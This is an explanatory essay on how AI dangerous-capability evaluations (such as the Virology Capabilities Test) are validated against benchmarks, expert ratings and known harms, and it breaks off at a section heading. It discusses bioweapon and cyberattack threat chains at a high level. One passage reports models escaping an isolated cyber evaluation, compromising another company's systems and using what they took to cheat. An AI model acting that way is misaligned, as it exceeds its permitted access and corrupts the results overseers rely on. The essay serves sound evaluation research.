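# Validating AI dangerous-capability evaluations against existing benchmarks, expert judgement and known harms

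## What a dangerous-capability evaluation has to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that build advanced AI models run these tests on their own systems. Government bodies also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models from several developers. The results influence whether a company releases a model, who can use its riskier functions and which safeguards the company adds. They have also begun to matter legally. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns (2025) quotes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and lists benchmarks (standard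 sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) as one way to determine whether it does.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so success on a hard task is not enough to show danger. Whether a capability weakens such a constraint depends on who is using the model. A state laboratory already has trained staff, equipment and materials, while a novice has almost none of these, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources, and the score has to be relevant to that account.

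A common biology test gives a model written problems about laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to CSIS, AISI reported in 2025 that the most capable models of the time outperformed experts on certain troubleshooting tasks. Treating that result as a sign of danger assumes that good written advice removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped somebody. Cyber tests require fewer assumptions because cyberattacks happen on computers, so evaluators can put a model in an isolated network and watch how much of an attack it completes without human help. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months.

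### Why the harm itself cannot be the yardstick

Nobody can deliberately run the obvious check on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which would be to see whether models with high scores go on to cause more harm. The gravest harms are also so rare that even decades of waiting would yield few cases. Precautions make the record harder still to interpret. If a company restricts a model because of a high score and no harm follows, that outcome is equally consistent with a correct warning and a false alarm.

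CSIS points out that no test can fully reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis, and that after recent containment failures none should try. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The episode showed real offensive ability, but it also made the score unreliable, because a model that has obtained the solutions can pass tasks it could not otherwise do.

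Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which also cannot be observed directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that a tester with no adequate criterion (an outside measure that settles how much of the trait a person has) must rely on a pattern of indirect evidence. In its example, scores on a supposed test of anxiety-proneness correlate with sweating palms after news of a failed exam, with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an older anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. None of these measures defines anxiety, but together they make it hard to argue that the test measures something else, such as academic ambition.

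Evaluators of AI systems compare a new test with earlier benchmarks, experts' ratings and recorded harms. The comparison can be useful even if those measures are poor. Cronbach and Meehl recount that people first trusted the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. That agreement alone would have given them no reason to prefer it to touch. The thermometer later replaced touch as the standard because observers agreed more closely on its readings and it showed regularities such as melting points more clearly.

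### Reliability and four kinds of validity

Suppose a team wants to measure a model's ability to help a novice through a virology protocol. The team writes two hundred problems, each describing a failed virology experiment, asks the model what to change next, and marks the answers using a guide supplied by specialists. The ability to help a novice is the construct, the property the test is meant to measure, and the written answers are only a proxy for it.

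Reliability is how closely scores agree when the team repeats the test or another rater marks the answers. Models often answer the same question differently on a second run, and two virologists may mark the same answer differently. Many teams now use a language model, called a judge model, to mark other models' answers, which adds further sources of variation. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations, lists agreement between judge models, agreement between judge and humans, and sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions as separate things to check. A reliable score can still mislead, because a marking guide that unintentionally rewards long answers will do so on every run.

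Validity is how well evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. It comes in several kinds, because the evidence does.

Content validity concerns how well the tasks cover the construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe test items as a sample from a universe that the tester must first define. Here the universe would be all the points in the protocol where a novice might fail. Two hundred problems about one stage would be a bad sample. A set limited to problems that people can state in writing would also be a bad sample, though less obviously, if many novices fail through poor handling that they could not describe.

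Criterion validity is agreement between a test score and an outcome observed outside the test. To check it for the troubleshooting test, the team would have to run trials comparing how far novices get on a harmless laboratory procedure when they work with a high-scoring model and when they work with a low-scoring one.

Convergent validity is agreement between a test and other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is weaker agreement between a test and measures of different constructs. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced both ideas and placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The team would therefore learn little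 more from a second set of written troubleshooting problems, marked by the same judge model under the same guide, than from rerunning the original test. Agreement with a comparator, the existing benchmark or measure with which the team compares its evaluation, is stronger evidence of validity when the comparator's method is more independent of the evaluation's.

Campbell and Fiske also argued that a correlation can be too high. They reanalysed a 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test, in which three subtests of that trait correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than they correlated with subtests of mental alertness. Those results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait. Kearns applies this argument to AI, saying that if scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no more strongly with scores on another mathematics benchmark than with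 scores on a geography quiz, they are not evidence of mathematical ability in particular. The same question applies to the troubleshooting test, whose scores may or may not reflect ability in virology in particular.

Evaluators commonly measure how well two tests agree by running both on the same set of AI models, called a model panel, and computing a rank correlation. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the models on each test and measures how far apart each model's two ranks are. Identical orders give +1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. With five models, one swap between neighbours lowers the figure from 1 to 0.9. Because the calculation uses only the models' order, a test on which every model scores below 10 per cent can correlate perfectly with one on which every model scores above 80 per cent.

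### Ranking models, ruling a danger out, ruling it in

Whether that loss matters depends on how the score will be used. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, applies the question of validity to the claims people base on a test rather than to the test itself. On his account, a tester sets out the inferences that lead from answers to score to conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each one, and then asks how plausible they are. Support for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of it. A team might establish that its score reflects skill in written troubleshooting and still have no case for using that score to block a model's release. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, advises testers to concentrate their evidence on the most questionable assumption. In a dangerous-capability evaluation,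 which assumption is most questionable depends on how the score is used.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of an evaluation, because it only requires showing that one model has more of the capability than another. An error that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but an uneven error can distort it. For example, complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models', so that the ranking partly reflects skill at following instructions. The team therefore needs scores reliable enough to separate neighbours in the ranking, plus convergent and discriminant evidence that the order reflects the capability.

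Ruling out a danger means claiming that a model cannot give the help described in the threat model. This claim depends on the absolute level of the score, so anything that lowers the score can undermine it. A high rank correlation with an older benchmark provides little support, because two tests can rank the models identically while both understate what all of them can do. The claim needs good content validity, since a gap in coverage may leave out the very step at which the model is helpful. It also needs evidence that the testers got the best out of the model, whose performance varies with prompts, tools, time and the skill of the user. An average over ordinary runs may not be enough, because a patient user can try many times. In evaluations by Phuong and colleagues, the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks even though a typical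 attempt failed.

Ruling a danger in means claiming that a model does give dangerous help, so the errors to worry about are those that inflate the score. The model may have seen the test items in training, or the marking may be lenient. Even if a high score is accurate, the remaining steps, such as getting materials and doing the physical work, might still stop the user. This use of the score therefore depends most on criterion validity. Models beat experts on written troubleshooting, but a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. A written test that cannot establish a danger may still rank models well because, as Kane observes, rejecting one use of a score need not invalidate the interpretation behind it.

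### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of benchmarking practice. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that plainly did not qualify, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims. A sample of 46 papers was reviewed twice, and agreement between the two reviews, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is moderate agreement, so the percentages should be treated as approximate.

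Just over half of the papers, 53.4 per cent, offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to measure. Even an explanation of why the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Some 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena, so at most that share computed a correlation. About a third included a human baseline, and 31.2 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of the papers a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two models exceeds chance. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers cite "harmlessness" as a typical case.

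Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6 per cent took at least some of their items from existing benchmarks. When a new test shares items with the benchmark it is compared against, those items account for part of the correlation between the two sets of scores, so agreement is weaker evidence that the new test is valid.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, build a representative set of tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim to validity. Some of these apply readily to the troubleshooting test. To measure only the phenomenon, the team would test virology knowledge separately and see how much of the score it accounts for. To analyse the errors, they would check whether wrong answers reflect bad troubleshooting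 or a misread question.

The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. Many dangerous-capability evaluations are released this way, and their record could be better or worse than 53.4 per cent.

### Which measures ought to agree

More correlations would not by themselves fix this. Suppose the troubleshooting test correlates at 0.9 with a general biology quiz. Its makers could report that as convergent validity. If the correlation were 0.3 instead, they could report that the new test measures something the quiz misses. Neither result is evidence that the test is valid if its makers would count both as success.

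Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down a theory of a capability before they build benchmarks for it. This follows Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of strict or statistical laws that tie it to other constructs and to observations. In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first state which tasks make up the capability and how it should relate to other capabilities. They then build a benchmark for each task and check its content validity, its criterion validity and its agreement with independent benchmarks of the same task. Finally, they combine the task scores into a capability score, test many models, and check whether the correlations match the stated expectations. If they do not match, researchers revise the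 benchmarks or the theory.

His worked example is reasoning. He borrows an established theory of human cognitive abilities, which predicts that reasoning scores rise with working memory and are unrelated to emotional intelligence. A network for laboratory troubleshooting might predict that scores agree closely with those on an independently written troubleshooting test, less closely with those on a general biology test, and little with those on a contract law test. It might also predict that novices get better results when they use high-scoring models. Each prediction could fail, so its success would be some evidence that the evaluation is valid.

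Freiesleben defends this approach against two rivals. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that nobody can yet show that such inner causes exist for complex capabilities in language models, and that if they do exist, their effects should include the right correlations. He finds Kane's approach sound on how to justify inferences but lacking detail on what the construct is, and notes that Kane himself uses nomological networks for theoretical constructs. That criticism matters less for dangerous capabilities than for reasoning, because a dangerous-capability score is meant to inform a decision as well as measure a construct. An evaluator plausibly needs both a network to specify what the score should agree with and Kane's chain of inferences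 to establish which uses of the score are justified.

Few psychologists meet this demand in their own field, according to Schimmack, who concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Dangerous-capability research has neither a tested theory like the one Freiesleben borrows for reasoning nor a validated standard to compare new tests against. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two tests that should agree do not, researchers cannot tell from the correlation whether the fault lies in one test, the other or the idea of the construct. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark-making is still a young craft.

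Cronbach and Meehl noted that someone who rejects the theoretical network behind a test cannot accept a validation built on it. One biosecurity specialist may think that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, while another thinks they fail because they lack good advice. The two can look at the same correlations for the troubleshooting test and reasonably disagree about whether it measures anything dangerous.

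## Having experts define the danger and write the tasks

An evaluator who sets written troubleshooting problems has already assumed that the specialist who blames a lack of good advice is right. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who build safety evaluations at a company called Pattern Labs, make this choice before writing any tasks. They start from the decision that the score will inform, which determines which threats matter. The evaluator then uses each threat model to identify the capabilities an attacker would need, and sets a level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

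Their running example is an official who must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help people attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the official worries about software developers who work at these sites but know little about cyberattacks. These people can already program and know the target, so testing whether a model helps with either would be of little use. They are more likely to get stuck moving from a computer they control to more important ones on the same network, so the evaluation should test whether the model helps with that. A possible threshold is that the model's code makes the move and does damage in 10 per cent of attempts. If the official worried about outsiders instead, the evaluation would also need to test whether the model helps with researching the target.

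Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, because a dispute over it is much more damaging once the results are in. As an example of skipping the earlier steps, they point to several teams that measured cyber capability with challenges from CSAW, a long-running hacking competition. Some of those challenges require little more than finding a path through a maze, so a model can score higher by getting better at mazes without becoming more dangerous.

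The list of steps is longer in biology, and many of them are physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from a malicious intention, through an idea and a genetic sequence, to a live agent that somebody must then grow, test and disperse. No single set of questions could cover all of that. Cai (2025) explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, aims for one evaluation per capability, so that evaluators can combine them into a suite for each route to harm and rearrange it when the threats change. SecureBio's best-known evaluation, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers one point on the chain, where an experiment has failed and the person running it doesn't know why.

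### How virologists wrote the VCT

For the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (almost six years on average), some by email and others at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, although AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that accompanied the test's release, gives the number of experts as 57. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

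Other experts then reviewed and edited every question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts also tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

Uplift is the help people get from a model beyond what their other tools would give them, so the search filter removes questions that a beginner could answer with a search engine. But many of the problems that novices get stuck on may well have answers online, so the remaining questions are not a representative sample of those problems. A score of 60 per cent on the VCT therefore does not mean that a model removes 60 per cent of a novice's obstacles.

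SecureBio also left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to include. Excluding the hazardous virology is sensible, but it weakens content validity because that material is probably the most relevant to the threat model. An evaluator has to assume that a model good at neighbouring techniques would be good at the omitted ones too.

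SecureBio says explicitly that the VCT does not measure hazardousness itself. Every technique in it is standard, and researchers use them all daily for beneficial work. The experts' choice of topics connects the test to harm, which is easier to see in two later tests that SecureBio modelled on the VCT. For the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, an expert panel chose pathogens of especially high concern for misuse. For the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a panel chose methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The two tests are similar in style, but their relevance to harm differs greatly because of the panels' judgement.

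### Why experts averaged 22.1 per cent

SecureBio measured an expert baseline by asking virologists which areas they knew best and giving each of them questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, nobody answered questions they had helped to write or review. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen virologists took part. They averaged 22.1 per cent, while OpenAI's o3, the leading model when the test came out in April 2025, scored 43.8 per cent.

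Those two figures cover different questions, because o3 took the whole test and each expert took only part of it. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts. This comparison is fairer, and it is demanding for the model because the experts were answering questions in their chosen specialties.

The scoring probably explains part of why people with years of practice missed almost four-fifths of the questions in their own specialities. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) note that SecureBio measured the baseline with a "multiple-response" format. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the correct ones and none of the others. This format is harder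 for models than choosing a single answer or writing a free response.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a fairly modest advantage on each judgement can double the overall score. Suppose that every question had five statements and that a person's mistakes on them were independent. Someone who judged 74 per cent of the statements correctly would get 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22 per cent, of the questions right. Someone would need to judge about 85 per cent of the statements correctly to reach 43.8 per cent. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, reports that o3 performed twice as well as expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions, and a similarly modest advantage could produce that result. A score of 22 per cent also does not mean that virologists give bad advice four times out of five.

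The answers may also be open to dispute, since each one records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio interprets the results to mean that individual experts are surprisingly bad at identifying their field's consensus, while models are good at it, which it attributes to training data that contain the views of many specialists. That may be right, but laboratories also differ in their habits, and a specialist who disagrees with the answer key might be giving advice that works. SecureBio itself noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Ho and Berg add that the problems are close to the limits of expert consensus, though they think it implausible, given the review process, that half the answers are wrong.

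As a rough check, the best models now score about 61 per cent, so at most about 39 per cent of the questions can have a wrong answer key. Even if the experts got all of those wrong, they would have scored only about 36 per cent on the rest. Wrong keys therefore cannot explain most of the low baseline, unless the models have learned the same mistakes that the question-writers made. The low baseline more likely reflects a mixture of hard questions and harsh scoring, with some disputed answers. To separate these causes, SecureBio could ask new specialists to answer the same questions independently and report how often they agree with one another and with the key. If they agree with one another but not with the key, the key is probably wrong.

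### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, outscoring every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest figure, about 61 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, some three points above GPT-6 Astra.

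GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts, as it did on the original. If the model had relied on clues in the wording of the original questions, its score should have fallen. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models performed about as well as teams of top virologists, which fits SecureBio's idea that models reproduce a consensus that individual specialists know only in part.

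SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score for GPT-6.2 Astra. This makes sense for a test of what a model can do, but it becomes misleading when a model refuses most of the questions. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused over 90 per cent of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the remainder. The questions it answered could well have been the easier ones.

Companies' own figures can be even harder to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined how three developers reported their VCT results. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came from an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions. Google's report included confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the reports for o3 and Claude Opus 4 included the baseline but no confidence intervals.

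An expert baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Once a model has outscored every expert, the baseline can't show whether another five points make it more dangerous. AI Frontiers makes the related criticism that some companies now set their thresholds so high that a real virologist would fall below the level of concern. If working virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm, a threshold above their scores is too high. The threshold should be based on the threat model, which here concerns what a novice lacks, and that may be much less than expertise.

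### Two tests with other purposes

Companies often report the VCT alongside two older sets of questions, which later evaluation suites have also reused. One, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers wanted to support "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Short factual questions suit that purpose because researchers can ask them before and after the removal to check whether the knowledge is gone.

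They are much less suited to measuring practical help. Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz, and Gekker and colleagues point out that a model gets the same credit whether it guesses the right answer, reaches it by eliminating wrong options or fully understands it. The scoring can also understate ability. Some of the cyber questions require a model to work through a procedure by reasoning alone, and a model that makes a mistake after getting 90 per cent of the way gets no credit.

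FutureHouse built the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) to test whether AI systems could be useful research assistants in biology. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that FutureHouse introduced into a published laboratory protocol. This is a reasonable test for an assistant who checks a colleague's work, but a weaker test of danger, because artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make and, as Ho and Berg observe, an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

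AI Frontiers reports that experts averaged 60 per cent on WMDP, where OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 per cent, and 79 per cent on ProtocolQA, where o3 scored 78 per cent. These averages are not directly comparable with the experts' 22.1 per cent on the VCT, because the tests differ in format and in how carefully they matched questions to specialists. The lower VCT average therefore doesn't show that virologists know less than other biologists. "Expert level" depends on the questions and the people tested, and a model can reach it on all three tests for quite different reasons.

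Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than either of the others, because it is designed to test tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) and techniques relevant to animal viruses. The older tests can still help rule out a danger. A model that failed WMDP would lack even textbook knowledge and would be unlikely to guide anyone through a virology protocol. But few leading models fail it now, and passing it is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

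### What AI companies reported in 2025

Ho and Berg's review, published in June 2025, covered the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had carried out any. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Among the other three, automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of the ten evaluations Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, 50 per cent of the four OpenAI reported for o3 and o4-mini, and 80 per cent of the five Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

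Most of the published benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The VCT was the exception. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 called it saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8 per cent. The disagreement is partly about what a baseline is for, because passing it may be a good reason for a company to add safeguards even when the test can still separate models.

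Evaluations other than the published benchmarks were difficult to judge. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with and without its model, and it set its level of concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent. Anthropic did not report whether scores could exceed 100 per cent, and it did not publish the marking guide. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for individual evaluations. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but they doubt that this explains every omission. OpenAI, for example, did not report whether the people probing its safeguards were experts.

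They also worried that companies have an incentive to test lightly, and that outside evaluators often lacked access to new models before release. Access has since improved in some cases. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week before its launch and compared it with other developers' models on the same questions, so readers no longer rely only on what OpenAI chooses to report.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons such as a pandemic pathogen. In their review, Ho and Berg conclude that the existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections.

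Both conclusions can hold, because Anthropic had not claimed that the danger was real. It said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". To support that claim, it is enough that the tests no longer provided evidence of safety. Low scores on easy benchmarks had been decent evidence that models were safe, but the results became ambiguous once models began to do well. The weakness of this position is that if a high score justifies precautions only because nobody knows what it means, further high scores on similar tests cannot show whether the precautions are needed. A company would need a different kind of evidence to lift them.

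### What question-writers leave out

Peppin and colleagues are much more sceptical. They reviewed the research available in 2024 and asked whether the threat models were sound and the methods for testing them robust. Of the four studies they found on planning an attack with a language model, one had no comparison group using only the internet. Two others found no statistically significant benefit from the model, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3 described a "minor uplift" without making its significance clear. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk.

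That conclusion concerned GPT-4 and its contemporaries and cannot be applied to models that outscore every virologist on the VCT. Their criticism of the method remains more relevant. They argue that information is an early part of the chain, and they knew of no study that had measured how better information affects later steps. They want evaluators to analyse the whole chain, including materials, facilities and hands-on skill, and to state their threat models much more precisely.

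Having experts write the questions answers some of this criticism. Peppin and colleagues say the key issue is whether a model offers more than the internet already does, and the VCT's search filter addresses this directly, though only for single questions. They also complain that researchers commonly overlook tacit knowledge. SecureBio set out to capture this knowledge, which colleagues share in lab meetings and corridors, and only people who have worked in a laboratory could have supplied it.

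However, a question that a virologist can write down, with an answer other experts agree on, tests only knowledge that can be put into words. An expert who knows that beginners usually fail through poor handling has no good way to turn that into a question, so the questions tend to cover the obstacles that a language model is best able to remove.

People disagree about how much this matters. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the role of manual skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. They also point out that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. The VCT measures nearly the right thing for someone who has the equipment and manual skill but lacks advice.

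The VCT measures less directly how much a model would help a true beginner. Its questions describe the experiment clearly and pick out the relevant details, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and know what to report. Cai acknowledges that the test covers only a single exchange, so the model can't ask what else the user saw. SecureBio concedes that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that people can learn enough to do so from tutorials, manuals and the models themselves. This is plausible, but the VCT does not test it.

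Cross-review doesn't help with such gaps, because the reviewers are virologists too. They can spot a wrong answer or a badly worded scenario, but they have no particular knowledge of how attackers obtain materials, avoid notice or give up. Peppin and colleagues say that AI safety papers and the established literature on managing biological risks seldom cite each other. Adding people who have studied past weapons programmes to the panel, or drawing tasks from recorded incidents, might produce a different list of obstacles.

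The list matters because people already base large claims on it. AI Frontiers argues that publicly available models with a virologist's skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because those skills would spread from a few hundred virologists from top programmes to hundreds of millions of users. The calculation works only if the main obstacle for those users is a lack of the kind of skill the VCT tests. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people already have the skills and materials needed, and argue that materials, equipment and laboratory practice would still stop most others. Higher VCT scores cannot settle this, because every question is about someone who has already got as far as running the experiment.

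## Checking scores against expert ratings

A computer marks every answer in the VCT against a key, which restricts the test to problems with a settled answer. Evaluators who want to cover more of the path to harm ask for longer work, such as a plan, or press a model for help over several turns. Marking this work takes a specialist's judgement rather than a key, but one evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts, so many teams use a judge model instead. The score's accuracy then depends on whether the judge marks roughly as specialists would, which teams can check by having specialists mark some of the same answers.

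### How to run the comparison

The team first chooses which answers the experts will rate. If most answers are harmless, a random sample of fifty may include only a handful of dangerous ones, too few to show much about how the judge scores them. Sampling across the whole range of scores is better. The sample should still include plenty of answers that the judge rated safe, because any dangerous answers it missed will be among them.

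*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models approach high-stakes risk predictions, gives a good example of fair sampling. Its researchers picked 105 responses before the judge had marked any of them, covering five models and every combination of prompt and subject. They added 45 that were unusual or hard to mark, and reported the two sets separately so that the hard cases did not distort the main result. They also checked the judge on 21 responses from another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Such rechecks are useful because a judge that marks older models accurately may do worse on newer ones, whose mistakes can be harder to spot.

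Next, the team removes model names and machine scores from the material that the experts see. An expert who sees a score can easily accept it even if they would not have given it themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which tests models on business cases, graders first scored the answers on their own, and their scores correlated with the machine judge's at 0.54. When they then saw the judge's scores, they rated 96 per cent of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. The correlation was close to the graders' agreement with one another, so the judge may have been about as good as another grader, but the 96 per cent makes it look far better.

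Several experts then rate each answer independently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recruited 46 technical experts and 32 operational experts to assess attack plans. At least two experts of each type rated every plan. Technical experts can check the science, while operational experts are presumably better at judging whether someone could carry out the plan. Using both partly addresses the objection that a panel of only virologists knows little about how attackers work.

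The team measures how well the experts agree with one another before comparing them with the judge. If the experts often disagree, a judge that disagrees with them may be no worse than one more expert. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a benchmark of biological discovery, checks for this with the Alt-test, which sets one expert aside at a time and compares how well that expert and the judge each agree with the remaining experts. The judge passed against a panel of three experts, but its task was easier than judging dangerous answers usually is, because it only had to compare each answer with a reference answer.

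### What the agreement statistics miss

The simplest statistic is the share of answers on which two raters agree, but it can be badly misleading. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the judge and the researchers agreed on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. But the judge had rated every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies the researchers found.

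Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the judge always used the label "faithful" and the researchers used it 97.1 per cent of the time, so chance agreement and observed agreement are both 97.1 per cent and kappa is 0. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a judge that called every answer safe would also get a kappa of 0, however high its raw agreement.

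Kappa can also be hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tests models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Two experts reviewed a judge model's explanations for its marks and agreed on the quality of 66 per cent of them. Because one label was so common, the agreement expected by chance was 61 per cent, and kappa was only 0.12. The experts may have had different standards, or the sample may have contained too few of the rarer cases to measure their agreement reliably. Kappa alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, which is another reason to sample across the range.

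Basic kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Scores of 1 and 5 out of 5 for the same answer count as the same level of disagreement as scores of 4 and 5. Weighted kappa fixes this, but both versions are designed for two raters who each score every answer.

Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and can count large disagreements more heavily. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that Krippendorff regarded 0.80 as the threshold for reliable conclusions and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.80 for any score that decides whether a company can deploy a model. But alpha reduces all disagreement to one number, so a rater who marks everything ten points too low can lower it as much as a rater who makes scattered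 mistakes, although the first problem is much easier to correct.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a continuous scale, such as marks out of 100. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining error)

This version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures absolute agreement, so a rater who is stricter than the others lowers it. Another version leaves out the variance between raters and only measures whether they place the answers in similar relative positions. Both versions depend on how much the answers in the sample vary. If the variance between answers is 400 and all other variance adds up to 100, the ICC is 0.80. If the same raters are equally careful with a more uniform set of answers, with a variance of 100,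 the ICC falls to 0.50. Sampling evenly across the range of scores can therefore produce a higher ICC than the ordinary mix of answers would, so a team should say how it drew its sample.

None of these statistics shows whether the raters are right. Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly about it. Of 55 papers in Caban's survey, mostly on evaluating AI agents, 26 did not report even one agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field could be lower.

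### How FUSE used three experts

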